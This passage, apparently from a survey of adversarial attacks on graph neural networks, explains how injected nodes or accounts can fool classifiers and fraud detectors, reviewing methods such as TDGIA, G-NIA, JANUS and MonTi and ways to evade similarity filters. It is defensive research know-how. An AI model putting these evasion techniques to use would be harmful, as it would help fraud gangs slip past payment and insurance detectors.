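| Maximum | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 |

Under a sum or a maximum, zero-risk neighbours can't hide a risky one because they don't dilute its effect. But this also means that an honest person's other neighbours don't protect them from a risky one. Take an account with a risk of 0.2 whose neighbours all have a risk of 0.1. Under the maximum, one payment from an account with a risk of 0.9 raises its score from 0.15 to 0.55, whether it has four neighbours or 4,000. Under the mean, with four neighbours, the score would rise only to 0.23.

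The protection against hiding is also weaker in practice than in the table. A trained network takes the sum or maximum separately for each position in a vector, and a high number in some positions may indicate honesty. A new neighbour can then add evidence of honesty as easily as evidence of fraud.

Experimental results differ on which rule is safest. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska compared all three in GraphSAGE models and found that the mean was the least robust on Amazon and on two networks of scientific papers when an attacker could delete edges. When the attacker could only add edges, the mean was clearly the least robust only on Amazon. The tests with added edges gave the attacker just one randomly chosen candidate edge into each node, so they provide little evidence about an attacker who can choose edges freely.

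Kohli and Sikdar (2026), in *PEANUT*, found the opposite order, with the mean losing less accuracy than the sum. They added new nodes whose features were all zero and whose links had carefully chosen fractional weights. When the new nodes numbered 5% of the Cora network, the accuracy of GIN, which normally sums the vectors of a node's neighbours, fell by 51.74 percentage points. Switching GIN to the mean reduced the loss to 4.70 points. GraphSAGE lost 3.09 points with the mean and 49.26 with a sum. The mean helps here because it divides by the total weight of a node's links.

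However, this resilience depended on the new nodes being blank. When Kohli and Sikdar gave them random positive features, GraphSAGE with the mean lost 54.52 points. They also assumed that the model accepts any positive link weight without checking it. If a graph's link weights should all be one or zero, a range check would stop the attack in this form. The two studies gave the attacker different powers, which probably explains much of their disagreement. Neither shows that one rule is safest in general.

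Models that score a whole graph, such as a molecule, also use a sum, average or maximum to combine all the node vectors at the end. *Enhancing Graph Classification Robustness with Singular Pooling* (2025) derived limits on how far an attack can move the result. The limit for a sum grows as the graph becomes denser, the limit for an average shrinks in larger or sparser graphs, and the limit for a maximum depends on a single node.

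In an attention model such as GAT, the weights add up to one, and the model computes each weight from the features of the two nodes it connects. A new neighbour's features therefore affect both its contribution and the weight given to it. In the example, one neighbour with a risk of 0 clears the account if it receives more than a third of the attention. With half of the attention it lowers the score to 0.45, and with a twentieth only to 0.585 (assuming the old neighbours share the rest equally). Attention could protect an account if the model has learned to ignore unfamiliar neighbours, or expose it if an attacker finds features that receive a high weight.

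### Influence from two links away

With two rounds of message passing, an attacker can affect an account without linking to it. Suppose the firm applies its formula twice, using the first-round scores as the risks for the second round. If the first-round scores of the account's four neighbours also average 0.6, its final score is still 0.6.

One of those neighbours has a risk of 0.8 and two neighbours of its own with a mean risk of 0.7, so its first-round score is 0.75. If someone links a spotless new account to this neighbour, that score drops to 0.63. The neighbour's score is one of four values in a mean that makes up half of our account's final score, so an eighth of the drop carries over to our account, whose final score falls from 0.6 to about 0.585. Linking the new account directly to ours would have lowered it to 0.54.

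Adding more accounts around that one neighbour lowers our account's score only a little more. The neighbour's first-round score can't fall below 0.4, half its own risk, which would leave our account at about 0.56. An attacker who can't link to the account directly has to lower the scores of several of its neighbours at once.

Zügner and colleagues compared direct and indirect attacks on Cora. A GCN classified 90% of the targets correctly before the attack, 1% after changes to the target's own links and features, and 67% when the attacker could only make changes through five of the target's neighbours. On a network of political blogs, indirect changes reduced accuracy only from 93% to 86%.

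When someone adds a neighbour to our account, the second round passes the effect on to the account's other neighbours, which are two links from the added one. In an example from Reddit, Tao and colleagues added one node with one edge, and the model misclassified nine nodes.

The second round is also why Kohli and Sikdar could do damage with blank nodes. A blank node collects its neighbours' features in the first round and passes them on to its other neighbours in the second. A new account with no history can therefore connect a risky customer to a respectable one and bring some of the respectable customer's features into the risky customer's score.

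### New links between existing accounts

The same arithmetic applies to an added edge between two existing accounts, except that the attacker can't choose the other account's features. If the safest account willing to accept a payment has a risk of 0.1, linking to it lowers our account's score to 0.55, compared with 0.54 for a purpose-built account. The link also raises the recipient's score, from 0.10 to 0.225 in a single round if its only other neighbour also has a risk of 0.1.

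Existing nodes still give an attacker plenty to choose from. Chen, Li and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN and tried every possible change to a single edge of each node:

| Network | Nodes flipped by adding one edge | Nodes flipped by deleting one edge |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.57% | 14.26% |
| Citeseer | 84.66% | 13.77% |

On both networks, every node that a deletion could flip could also be flipped by an addition. Deletion can only shift weight among the node's existing neighbours. In our example, the best single deletion removes a neighbour with a risk of 0.8 and leaves the score at 0.57. Addition is also the change outsiders can usually make.

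*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) suggests that predictions are much harder to change. On a version of Cora, most of a GCN's predictions withstood several times as many edge changes as the node had neighbours, and nodes with one neighbour withstood a median of more than ten. But these figures come from one attack, so they show only that its changes failed, and a better choice of edges might have needed fewer. Chen, Li and colleagues, by contrast, tried every possible edge.

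The same paper argues that so much robustness can be a mistake. If an account with one neighbour gains ten new ones of a different kind, the new links may be good evidence that the account has changed. In artificial graphs where the ideal answer is known and links are informative enough, the best possible classifier changes its prediction, on average, after at most as many edge changes as the node has neighbours. A detector that never responded to new neighbours would be immune to these attacks but would gain nothing from using the graph.

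Neighbours added to manipulate a prediction also make an account less similar to its neighbours overall. Our account has a risk of 0.6, which equalled its neighbours' mean until we added three spotless accounts and lowered that mean to 0.34. Chen, Yang and colleagues measured such gaps by comparing each node's features with the weighted total of its neighbours' features. Node injection produced a distinct group of nodes that matched their neighbours far less well than any in the original graph, while changing existing edges shifted the distribution of these gaps only slightly.

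### What the example leaves out

A trained model doesn't use fixed halves. In the GraphSAGE models that Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska tested, each round computes

```
h′(v) = ReLU( W₁ × h(v) + W₂ × pooled neighbours + b )
```

where training sets the tables of weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. (The final round leaves it out.) If training makes W₂ small, neighbours matter little. Because of ReLU, an added neighbour can also have no effect at first and then a large one once some total rises above zero. Counting neighbours therefore doesn't tell us how many additions a real model would withstand.

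The example also assumes that safe neighbours make an account look safe. A fraud detector designed for heterophily may use the difference between an account and its neighbours instead of averaging it away. If many fraudsters in the training data had mostly honest customers as neighbours, adding safe neighbours might raise an account's fraud score.

Finally, the example treats a one-cent payment and a rent payment as the same link. Edge features let a model distinguish them, which can make new links much less useful to an attacker. If our account used a store five times during the window and a new account joined it there once, Meituan's formula would give their tie a strength of about 0.2. In a weighted mean where the four old neighbours each have a weight of 1, the new neighbour would lower our account's score to 0.59, instead of the 0.54 it would reach if the new neighbour also had a weight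 of 1. To get the full effect, the new account would have to shop at the same store on the same days as ours, every time.

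## How do attack algorithms decide what to add?

In the payment example, it was easy to see what to add because the firm used a single risk value and a formula short enough to work out by hand. A real GNN may combine hundreds of features using weights that the attacker has never seen, so researchers write algorithms that search for the most damaging additions.

### The search problem

In the notation introduced earlier, the algorithm chooses the new nodes' features F, their links B to existing nodes, and their links C to each other. Let f(t) be the trained model's prediction for target t on the enlarged graph, and y(t) the correct label. As Zou and colleagues define it, the attacker's problem is to

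```
maximise     the number of targets t with f(t) ≠ y(t)
subject to   number of new nodes ≤ n
             links per new node ≤ d
             features of new nodes within a permitted range
```

Attack algorithms track a quantity that changes gradually, because the number of errors stays the same until a prediction flips and so does little to guide the search. Tao and colleagues use the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The prediction flips when this difference falls below zero. An attacker who doesn't know the correct label can use the model's original prediction instead.

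To choose feature values, attack algorithms usually use the gradient, the rate at which the result changes with each input. In the payment example, adding one neighbour with risk x gives our account a score of 0.3 + 0.5 × (2.4 + x)/5. The gradient is 0.1, so lowering x by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.01. With 500 features, one calculation produces all 500 gradients. The algorithm changes every feature slightly in the direction that helps the attack, then repeats the process.

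Links are harder, because a link either exists or doesn't. An algorithm can still calculate a gradient by treating a link as if it had a strength t between 0 and 1. If the link is to a zero-risk neighbour, our account's score is 0.3 + 1.2/(4 + t). Judging by the slope at t = 0, a full link would lower the score from 0.6 to 0.525, but the actual score is 0.54. When several candidate links have similar effects, an error of this size can lead the algorithm to pick the wrong one. Features on Cora and Citeseer cause the same problem, because each one records whether a paper contains a particular word.

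Attack algorithms can't feasibly try every combination of features and links. Ju, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks*, calculate that there are more than 10^41 ways to choose 20 features out of 1,000 for a single node, before choosing its links. The choices also depend on each other, since the best features for a new node depend on which nodes it links to.

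Finally, calculating a gradient requires the model's parameters, which a payment firm keeps secret. The methods below differ mainly in how they work without those parameters.

### Searching on a surrogate

Attack algorithms most commonly decide what to add by calculating gradients on a surrogate model. This requires no queries to the target model, but the attacker needs to know the graph and some of the labels.

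This line of research began in 2018 with Nettack, an attack by Zügner and colleagues that changes existing links and features but adds no nodes. To handle discrete links, they simplified a GCN into a linear model, in which an algorithm can quickly recalculate the effect of each possible change, make the best one, and repeat. They focused mainly on models that the operator retrains on the altered graph, which a later section covers.

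Zou and colleagues split the injection problem in two. Their method, TDGIA, first decides which existing nodes to link to and only then works out the features. To choose the links, it gives each node v a vulnerability score:

```
vulnerability(v) = k₁ / √( d(v) × d ) + k₂ / d(v)
```

Here d(v) is the number of v's neighbours, d is the number of links each new node may have, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. The two fractions are roughly the weights that a GCN and a mean-based GraphSAGE would give to a new neighbour, so the score favours nodes with few links. The method also favours nodes that the surrogate still classifies confidently. It adds the new nodes in batches, so later choices can be based on the effects of earlier ones.

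To choose the features, Zou and colleagues changed the quantity the algorithm minimises. A standard choice is the logarithm of the correct class's probability, but its gradient grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The search then becomes unstable and concentrates on targets the model already misclassifies. In their version, a target stops affecting the search once the probability of its correct class falls below a set level.

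They tested TDGIA on a task from KDD Cup 2020, a data-mining competition. Contestants tried to cause errors on 50,000 scientific papers in a network of 659,574 by adding up to 500 nodes with up to 100 links each. Against the competition's 12 best defences, TDGIA reduced average accuracy, weighted towards the stronger defences, from 68.57% to 60.49%. The best contest entry had reduced it to 64.87%. Choosing links by vulnerability did almost twice as much damage as simpler ways of choosing them.

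Most of the leading attacks could cut a plain GCN's accuracy from 68.37% to below 35%, so the choice of defence mattered more here than the choice of attack. Zou and colleagues also had the advantage of being able to study the defences they attacked. Most of those defences removed any node with close to 100 links, so Zou and colleagues gave each new node at most 88.

The near-perfect results described in the previous section came from an optimiser that starts from scratch for each target and takes about a second per target. To avoid repeating the search, Tao and colleagues replaced the optimiser with G-NIA, a neural network that learns from practice targets how to design a new node. G-NIA produces the node's features first, then uses them to choose the link. During training, links have fractional strengths that a function pushes towards 0 or 1, with some random noise to encourage exploration.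 The finished attack rounds these strengths to 0 or 1.

G-NIA is about 500 times faster than the optimiser, which matters mainly to an attacker with thousands of targets. With one new node and one link, it made a GCN misclassify 99.90% of unseen targets on Reddit and 98.76% on a graph of products bought together.

These figures are for attackers who know the target model. When Tao and colleagues trained G-NIA against a GCN and then used it on a GAT, it still caused errors on 94.60% of targets on Reddit and 95.00% on the product graph. On Citeseer the error rate was only 36.49%, compared with 21.09% without an attack. Citeseer's features record only whether each word is present or absent, which probably makes it harder to create a node exaggerated enough to fool any model.

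### Learning from the model's answers

GA2C, an algorithm by Ju and colleagues, queries the target model instead of using a surrogate. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. One action creates a new node's features, and the next ones link the node to the graph. After each link, the program receives a reward based on how much the model's confidence in its original prediction has dropped, plus a bonus if the prediction changes.

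Adding three new nodes per target lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.5% to 57.1% on Cora, from 70.3% to 51.8% on Citeseer, and from 79.0% to 52.8% on Pubmed, a network of biomedical papers.

Ju and colleagues describe the attack as black-box, but the program has access to the whole graph, all its features, and the model's numerical scores. The scores make the attack more effective. When the researchers based the reward only on whether the prediction flipped, accuracy on Cora fell no further than 71.3%. A customer who learns only whether a payment went through has information closer to what this weaker attack used. A firm gives away considerably more if it shows its users a risk score.

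*Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, July 2026) added guidance to this approach. Its method, TIRBA, finds the class that the model ranks as second most likely for the target, averages the features of known nodes in that class, and steers the new node towards this average. Moving the target into the second most likely class should take the smallest change. Removing this guidance weakened the attack more than removing any other single part of the method.

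They allowed one new node with one link per target. The table gives the misclassification rates of a GCN, in percent:

| Network | No attack | Random new node | Best rival method | TIRBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 19.80 | 23.66 | 47.97 | 63.80 |
| Citeseer | 31.60 | 37.00 | 58.60 | 73.98 |
| Cora-ML (a variant of Cora) | 21.50 | 22.83 | 52.38 | 58.93 |
| Pubmed | 23.70 | 62.80 | 81.24 | 88.76 |

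The misclassification rate also depends on the model under attack. On Cora, it ranged from 51.08% for a GAT to 69.06% for SGC, a GCN reduced to a linear model.

A random node causes most of the damage in the Pubmed row, even though that row looks like the most impressive result. In tests by Ju and colleagues, however, adding one random node per target left accuracy on Pubmed unchanged at 79.0%. The two groups may have generated their random features differently. Pubmed's features are decimal numbers, so random values could easily be much larger than real ones.

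Lan and Yuan argue that an algorithm should choose features and links together, but TIRBA always uses a new node's first link to connect it to the target. With a budget of one link, it has no other link to choose, so the table shows only how well the method chooses features. They also didn't test the attack against any defence or report how many queries it needs. The number of queries matters because an operator could notice thousands of trial accounts long before the program had learned anything.

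### A formula instead of a search

Kohli and Sikdar published PEANUT in March 2026. It needs only one query and no surrogate or training. It also has a simpler aim, to change the model's outputs as much as possible in any direction, whether or not this flips a prediction.

The method rests on a result for a linear GNN with two rounds of message passing. Let H hold each node's features after the model has multiplied them by its learned weights, and let S hold the strengths of the links between existing and new nodes. If the new nodes are blank, they change the outputs by

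```
change = S × Sᵀ × H
```

Multiplying by Sᵀ and then by S corresponds to the two rounds in which blank nodes collect features and pass them on. Kohli and Sikdar proved that, for a fixed total of squared link strengths, the change is largest when the strengths follow the dominant eigenvector of H × Hᵀ. This eigenvector has one number per node, measuring how strongly the node follows the most prominent pattern in H. The blank nodes collect that pattern and spread it across the graph. An attacker can't see H, so the method approximates it with the model's outputs. It also sets any negative link strengths to zero.

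The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy SGC lost, with the loss from random link strengths in brackets:

| Network | Accuracy before | 1% new nodes | 5% new nodes | 10% new nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 86.90 | 0.73 (0.92) | 41.58 (33.32) | 58.74 (56.39) |
| Citeseer | 73.42 | 0.15 (0.32) | 8.88 (6.37) | 30.34 (23.86) |
| Pubmed | 83.02 | 6.33 (7.86) | 35.54 (29.39) | 42.12 (38.48) |

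The eigenvector makes the attack stronger at larger budgets, but random strengths alone cause most of the accuracy loss, and they work slightly better at 1%. With 5% new nodes on Cora, random strengths reduced the model's accuracy by twice as much as TDGIA, which reduced it by 16.03 points.

This is partly because the budget limits the sum of the squared link strengths, and small numbers have very small squares. On Cora, each new node's share of the budget allows about five ordinary links. Spread evenly over all 2,708 papers, the same share allows a total strength of more than 100. Much of the damage therefore comes from being able to create weak links to the whole graph, which few customers can do.

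The single query also has to return the model's outputs for every node, but a bank customer would see at most their own. The method is more realistic for graphs that normally have fractional links, such as networks of road sensors weighted by distance. On a network of 325 sensors, the method with a 10% budget raised the average error of an hour-ahead traffic forecast from 1.79 to 2.62. A simpler rule that set link strengths by each sensor's number of connections raised the error to 2.91.

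### Why injected nodes are easy to filter

Chen and colleagues, who proved that injection can do at least as much harm as modification against an undefended model, also showed that the same freedom gives the new nodes away. They measure the homophily of a node u by comparing its features x(u) with the weighted total of its neighbours' features:

```
h(u) = sim( x(u),  Σ x(j) / √( d(j) × d(u) ) ),   over the neighbours j of u
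```

The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of features that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones, and negative for opposed ones. In a simplified setting, Chen and colleagues proved that a step of a gradient search never makes a new node more similar to its target and usually makes it less similar. This makes sense because the new node is added to make the target look like a member of another class.

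A defender can exploit this by dropping any link whose two ends are no more alike than the least similar linked pair in the original graph. Chen and colleagues proved that injection then does no more harm than the modification attack it imitates. But the proof assumes that all members of a class have identical features, which makes honest neighbours easy to recognise. In a payment graph, a student and a hardware shop may be linked but have almost nothing in common, and a threshold low enough to keep their link will keep many others too.

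The filters nonetheless worked well in experiments. On Cora, TDGIA lowered the accuracy of the best similarity-based defence only from 85.74% to 83.44%.

Chen and colleagues then gave the attacker a way around such filters, which they call the harmonious adversarial objective. It adds a second term to the quantity that the algorithm minimises:

```
attack loss − λ × average h(u) over the new nodes
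```

The attack loss falls as the model's errors get worse, and the second term rewards new nodes for resembling their neighbours, with λ setting how much resemblance counts. With this term, TDGIA lowered the best filter's accuracy on Cora to 56.95%, and a variant that also adapts its choice of links lowered it to 42.18%. An ordinary neural network that ignored the links scored 61.75%, so a defender relying on these filters would have done better without the graph.

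Chen and colleagues also tested stronger defences, which combine several protections, including training on deliberately disturbed data. These held up better, and the best kept at least 75.25% accuracy on Cora under every attack. Increasing concealment with a higher λ also made the attack slightly weaker against a GCN with no defence, so an attacker who can't see the defences has to guess how much resemblance to aim for.

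### Unnoticeable by what measure?

*JANUS* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) criticises the harmonious objective as an indirect measure of authenticity, because a new node can resemble its neighbours and still look unlike any real node. Its method also uses reinforcement learning, but it penalises new nodes in two further ways.

One penalty measures how far the new node's features are from those of a sample of well-connected real nodes near the target. As Zhang and colleagues define it, the penalty for a single new node is the squared distance between its features and those of the nearest node in the sample. The other penalty concerns the graph's structure. A second neural network learns to tell real parts of the graph from altered ones, and the attack has to produce changes that this network can't detect.

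They tested the result with an isolation forest, a standard program for finding outliers. On the product graph, it detected the new nodes with an AUC of 0.48, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It detected the nodes from TDGIA with the harmonious objective with an AUC of 0.90, even though those nodes were designed to pass a different test of resemblance. But this was one detector on one graph, and an isolation forest doesn't learn from known fakes. A platform that has already caught some could train a detector on them.

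With one new node and one link, JANUS and TIRBA do similar damage to a GCN on three datasets. JANUS raised the misclassification rate by about 42 percentage points on Cora and Citeseer and by 68 on Pubmed, while TIRBA raised it by 44, 42 and 65 points, respectively. On Cora-ML, JANUS raised it much more than TIRBA did, by 65 points compared with 37. This comparison is rough because Lan and Yuan did not include JANUS among the methods they compared, and the error rates before the attack differed between the two studies.

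The studies disagree about whether concealment makes an attack weaker. On Citeseer, JANUS caused errors on 66.9% of targets with both penalties and 43.2% without them, even though the GCN had no defence. Zhang and colleagues conclude that concealment makes attacks more effective, while Chen and colleagues found that it made them slightly less effective. The results may differ because the methods search differently. A program that learns by trial and error has a huge number of features to try, and a penalty that keeps it close to real nodes narrows the search, much as the class average does in TIRBA. Gradients already give an algorithm a direction to search in, so a penalty can only weaken its attack.

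Testing nodes one at a time also does little to show how the additions look together. To test JANUS against defences, Zhang and colleagues added 1,000 nodes to Citeseer, which has 3,327. With a well-known similarity filter in place, JANUS caused the model to misclassify 60.4% of targets, compared with 49.6% for TDGIA with the harmonious objective. A payment firm would notice its customer base growing by 30% overnight, even if each new account looked natural.

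The word "unnoticeable" (or a near-synonym) therefore covers quite different requirements:

| Work | What the attack must keep small or realistic | What could still look odd |
|---|---|---|
| Zügner and colleagues | The number of changes, the distribution of links per node, and which features occur together | Links between nodes with nothing in common |
| Zou and colleagues | The number of new nodes, their links, and the range of each feature | Strange combinations of ordinary values |
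| Tao and colleagues | One new node, with features in the normal range or a limited number of words | Strange combinations of values or words |
| Ju and colleagues | An average number of links and features per new node | Words that rarely appear together |
| Chen and colleagues | The resemblance between new nodes and their neighbours | Nodes unlike any real one |
| Zhang and colleagues | The distance to nearby real nodes, and the structure around the target | The number of new nodes |
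| Kohli and Sikdar | The number of new nodes and the total of squared link strengths | Blank nodes with faint links to much of the graph |
| Lan and Yuan | One new node with one link, and a penalty on the total of its feature values | Many small feature values where real nodes have a few large ones |

All of these requirements concern the graph and the features that the model receives. A fraud team at a payment firm can also check when accounts were opened, whether several use the same phone, and where their money came from. On a citation network, the attacker still has to turn plausible word counts into a readable paper, a problem that a later section discusses. Fraudsters who work as a group also need their accounts to look natural together, which is the aim of MonTi, the attack that Choi and colleagues tested on insurance claims and reviews.

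## How well do fraud detectors withstand groups that add accounts?

Some fraud detectors withstand groups that add accounts far better than others. When Choi and colleagues tested the MonTi attack on three specialised detectors and three kinds of fraud, the share of fraud that the detectors missed rose by 40 percentage points in one case and by less than two in another. All three detectors were designed to cope with camouflage, in which fraudulent nodes link to honest ones or imitate them.

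### Camouflage

*Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes camouflage of a node's features from camouflage of its links. Someone who posts a fake review can camouflage its features by adding special characters that confuse a text filter, or by having a language model write the review. They can camouflage its links by also posting ordinary reviews or connecting to reputable users.

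Fraudsters can also hide by leaving links out. Liu, Ao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pick and Choose* that financial fraudsters avoid trading with each other so that the discovery of one doesn't expose the rest. According to Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, some fake accounts on social networks link densely to each other, while others avoid such links and connect to as many real accounts as they can.

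It is hard to measure how much camouflage goes on. Dou and colleagues scored how often linked Yelp reviews share a label (fake or genuine). The score was 0.90 for reviews by the same user, but only 0.05 for reviews that gave the same product the same star rating. They take the low score to mean that only 5% of the reviews linked to a fake review by product and star rating are also fake, which they attribute partly to camouflage and partly to the rarity of fraud.

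Only 14.5% of the reviews are fake, so most neighbours of a fake review would be honest in any case. The graph's rules also link each five-star review to the product's other five-star reviews, whether or not the reviewer wants to hide among them. The low score therefore shows that averaging over neighbours will work badly, but it is little evidence of what fraudsters intend.

The labels are also approximate. A "fake" review in this dataset is one that Yelp's filter removed, and a "fraudulent" Amazon user is one whose reviews got less than 20% helpful votes. An attack that fools a detector on these data makes its output differ from labels based on Yelp's filter or Amazon users' votes.

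### Three detectors built to resist it

Dou and colleagues designed CARE-GNN, which filters out dissimilar neighbours before averaging the rest. Comparing features directly would not work well. Between reviews by the same user and reviews of the same product in the same month, the label score differed by 0.85, but the similarity of the features differed by only 0.04. CARE-GNN therefore trains a small network to give each node a fraud score s from its own features, and compares the scores:

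```
similarity(u,v) = 1 − | s(u) − s(v) |
```

For each type of link, CARE-GNN keeps a certain share of a node's neighbours, choosing those most similar to the node. The share starts at one half. After each training round, the model raises it by 0.02 if the kept neighbours are more similar than in the previous round, and otherwise lowers it by 0.02, until the share settles. On Yelp reviews, CARE-GNN reached an AUC of 75.70, compared with 62.07 for the best competing model and 52.47 for a plain GCN.

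In the payment example, the account had a risk of 0.6 and neighbours with risks of 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and adding three accounts with a risk of 0 was enough to clear it. Suppose the firm now keeps only the half of the neighbours most similar to the account. If the owner adds four accounts with a risk of 0, the filter drops all of them and the score is 0.6. But because the filter keeps a fixed share of the neighbours, adding more accounts lets some through. If the owner adds ten, the filter keeps seven of the 14 neighbours, including three new ones, and the score falls to 0.47. The attack needs more accounts than it did without the filter, but a group that has enough of them can still succeed.

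Liu and colleagues' detector, PC-GNN, instead drops every neighbour whose predicted probability of fraud differs from the node's own by more than a set limit. With a limit of 0.5, the filter would drop every zero-risk account, so adding them would not clear our account. However, four new accounts with a risk of 0.15 each would pass the filter and lower the score to 0.49.

PC-GNN also deals with the rarity of fraud and with missing links. It picks training nodes so that fraud appears more often than in the full graph, and it links fraudulent nodes that have similar scores. Adding these links requires knowing that both nodes are fraudulent, so it can help the model learn but can't restore a new account's missing links.

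*Label Information Enhanced Fraud Detection against Low Homophily in Graphs* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) presents GAGA, a detector that uses labels the firm already has. GAGA sorts a node's neighbours into known fraudsters, known honest users and unknowns, and averages each group separately. It does this for direct neighbours and again for nodes further away. It then combines the averages with a transformer, a network that learns how much weight each item in a list should give to the others.

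Suppose the firm has already confirmed that the two neighbours with a risk of 0.8 are fraudsters. The average of that group stays at 0.8 however many accounts the owner opens, because the new accounts are unlabelled and join the unknowns. Choi and colleagues give this as the reason GAGA held up relatively well in their tests.

This protection depends on having labels. Wang and colleagues note that when few of a node's neighbours are labelled, most fall into the unknown group and GAGA works like an ordinary GNN. Payment firms may often face this situation, since about 88% of the users in Weixin Pay's data had no label. An attacker might also use new accounts legitimately until the firm labels them honest, which would put them in the group where they could help the attacker most.

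### How the simulated gangs work

Choi and colleagues study a scenario in which a gang already has several fraudulent nodes in the graph and adds new ones so that the detector will classify the old ones as honest. The gang knows the graph and some of the labels but can't query the detector, so it uses a surrogate model to design the evasion attack.

The datasets don't record who worked with whom, so the researchers had to reconstruct the gangs:

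| Graph | Nodes | What counts as a gang | Average gang in the test | Average additions per gang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 16,488 articles | Fake articles that the same user tweeted | 11.6 articles | 52 nodes, 2,356 links |
| Reviews | 45,900 reviews | Fake reviews by the same user, or of the same product in the same month | 4.9 reviews | 25 nodes, 2,120 links |
| Insurance | 122,792 claims | Fraudulent claims, grouped with guidance from the insurer's experts | 5.5 claims | 19 nodes, 130 links |

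The insurance gangs are the most convincing, because people who investigate such fraud helped to define them. A news "gang" may just be the articles that one gullible user read. In all three cases, the gang adds roughly three to five times as many nodes as it tries to hide.

MonTi designs all the new nodes at once. Most earlier injection algorithms add one node at a time and give each the same number of links, so they can't coordinate the nodes. MonTi first selects up to 128 existing nodes within two links of the gang as possible contacts. It then passes the gang's nodes, these contacts and a blank placeholder for each new node through a transformer, which adjusts the description of each using all the others.

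MonTi produces features and links in parallel from the adjusted placeholders. It scales each feature to the range found in the graph. If features are either present or absent, as in the insurance data, it switches on as many for each new node as an average node has. To choose links, it scores how well each new node matches every gang member, contact and other new node. Each new node gets one link to the gang, and the rest of the link budget goes to the best matches overall, so some new nodes may get many more links than others.

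MonTi learns to do this on practice gangs by minimising

```
loss = average over gang members t of  max( fraud score(t) − honest score(t), 0 )
```

where both scores come from the surrogate. A member adds nothing to the loss once the surrogate considers it honest, so the algorithm concentrates on those still exposed. The new nodes don't appear in the loss at all. The experiment therefore doesn't tell us whether the detector would flag the 19 added insurance claims, each of which a real gang would have to file.

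### What the attack achieved

The table gives the percentage of the gangs' fraudulent nodes that each detector labelled honest. The attacker used a plain GCN as the surrogate.

| Graph | Detector | No attack | Best earlier attack | MonTi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | CARE-GNN | 48.0 | 60.7 | 88.4 |
| News | PC-GNN | 55.6 | 66.3 | 89.4 |
| News | GAGA | 21.7 | 25.8 | 41.3 |
| Reviews | CARE-GNN | 29.8 | 34.8 | 55.6 |
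| Reviews | PC-GNN | 59.1 | 63.6 | 94.2 |
| Reviews | GAGA | 28.0 | 28.8 | 29.6 |
| Insurance | CARE-GNN | 16.4 | 18.3 | 18.6 |
| Insurance | PC-GNN | 16.2 | 20.1 | 19.8 |
| Insurance | GAGA | 15.7 | 23.4 | 27.3 |

GAGA withstood the attack best on news and reviews, and its performance on reviews hardly changed, but it lost the most on insurance claims. Neither GAGA nor the filters were safest on every graph, so a firm would have to test a detector on its own graph.

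The attack barely changed the error rate on nodes outside the gang. On the news graph, CARE-GNN misclassified 18.72% of the other test nodes before the attack and 18.65% after it. A firm that monitors only overall accuracy would not notice that its detector had stopped catching a particular gang.

On the news graph, Choi and colleagues also replaced parts of MonTi with random choices. When they gave each new node the features of a randomly chosen real article, CARE-GNN still missed 78.2% of the gangs' articles, compared with 88.8% for the full method in the same tests. When they kept the designed features but chose the links at random, it missed 79.6%. So most of the damage to CARE-GNN didn't require a finely tuned design, and the copied features would look normal to a program that checks nodes one at a time. Against GAGA, copied features raised the miss rate only from 21.7% to 25.7%, while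 the full method raised it to 43.7%.

An attacker who knows the type of detector can train a surrogate of the same type from a different random start. On insurance claims, this raised GAGA's miss rate to 35.0% and CARE-GNN's to 26.8%, so the figures in the table understate what a better-informed gang could do. On reviews, it made the attack on CARE-GNN much weaker, lowering the miss rate from 55.6% to 31.9%, possibly because a surrogate that filters out most of the new nodes gives the attack algorithm little to learn from. An auditor who tests only the best-informed attacker could miss the most damaging attack.

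### Why the insurance claims were harder to hide

Choi and colleagues partly attribute the resistance of the insurance data to its discrete features. They also note that the news graph has denser links and larger gangs, which give the attacker more structures to try. The insurance gangs could add only about seven links per new claim, compared with more than 80 per new review. However, their budget for new nodes was larger, at 20% of the gang's neighbourhood, compared with 5% on the other two graphs.

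These explanations can't be complete, because the same attack on the same claims worked against simpler models. With matching surrogates, the miss rate rose from 27.7% to 99.5% for a GCN, from 16.8% to 100% for a GAT, and from 13.7% to 61.0% for GraphSAGE. Discrete features and a small number of links didn't protect those models, so the design of the specialised detectors must have mattered.

Filters may work better when a node's own features separate fraudulent nodes from honest ones. Before the attack, all three specialised detectors had an AUC above 92 on insurance claims, while on reviews they ranged from 77 to 90. If a detector can identify a fraudulent claim from its contents, it can also detect that an innocent-looking new neighbour differs from that claim. This would be encouraging for insurers, but the insurance data come from a single company.

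### Larger gangs did better, with more to spend

To study the effect of size, Choi and colleagues divided the news gangs by B, the number of nodes in the gang plus all their direct neighbours. The table shows miss rates before and after MonTi, again with a GCN as the surrogate:

| Size of neighbourhood (B) | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 48.0 → 58.7 | 54.5 → 61.6 | 16.4 → 28.0 |
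| 11 to 1,000 | 51.3 → 83.4 | 58.4 → 86.4 | 11.6 → 28.0 |
| Over 1,000 | 55.0 → 98.7 | 61.4 → 98.2 | 28.7 → 56.1 |

In one gang of 35 articles with a neighbourhood of 3,645, the attack raised GAGA's miss rate from 25.7% to 68.6%. Choi and colleagues conclude that large gangs are a particular threat, especially to CARE-GNN and PC-GNN, which filter neighbours one at a time without checking for groups.

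But a gang's budget grows with its neighbourhood. The number of new nodes it may add is

```
new nodes = 5% of B, rounded, with a minimum of 1 and a cap based on the average B
```

A gang in the smallest category could therefore add exactly one node, and a gang in the largest at least 50. The experiment can't separate the effect of a gang's size from the effect of adding more nodes. The payment example suggests that the number of additions matters a great deal, since ten new accounts got past a filter that had stopped four. In the smallest category, a single added article could raise GAGA's miss rate by more than 11 points.

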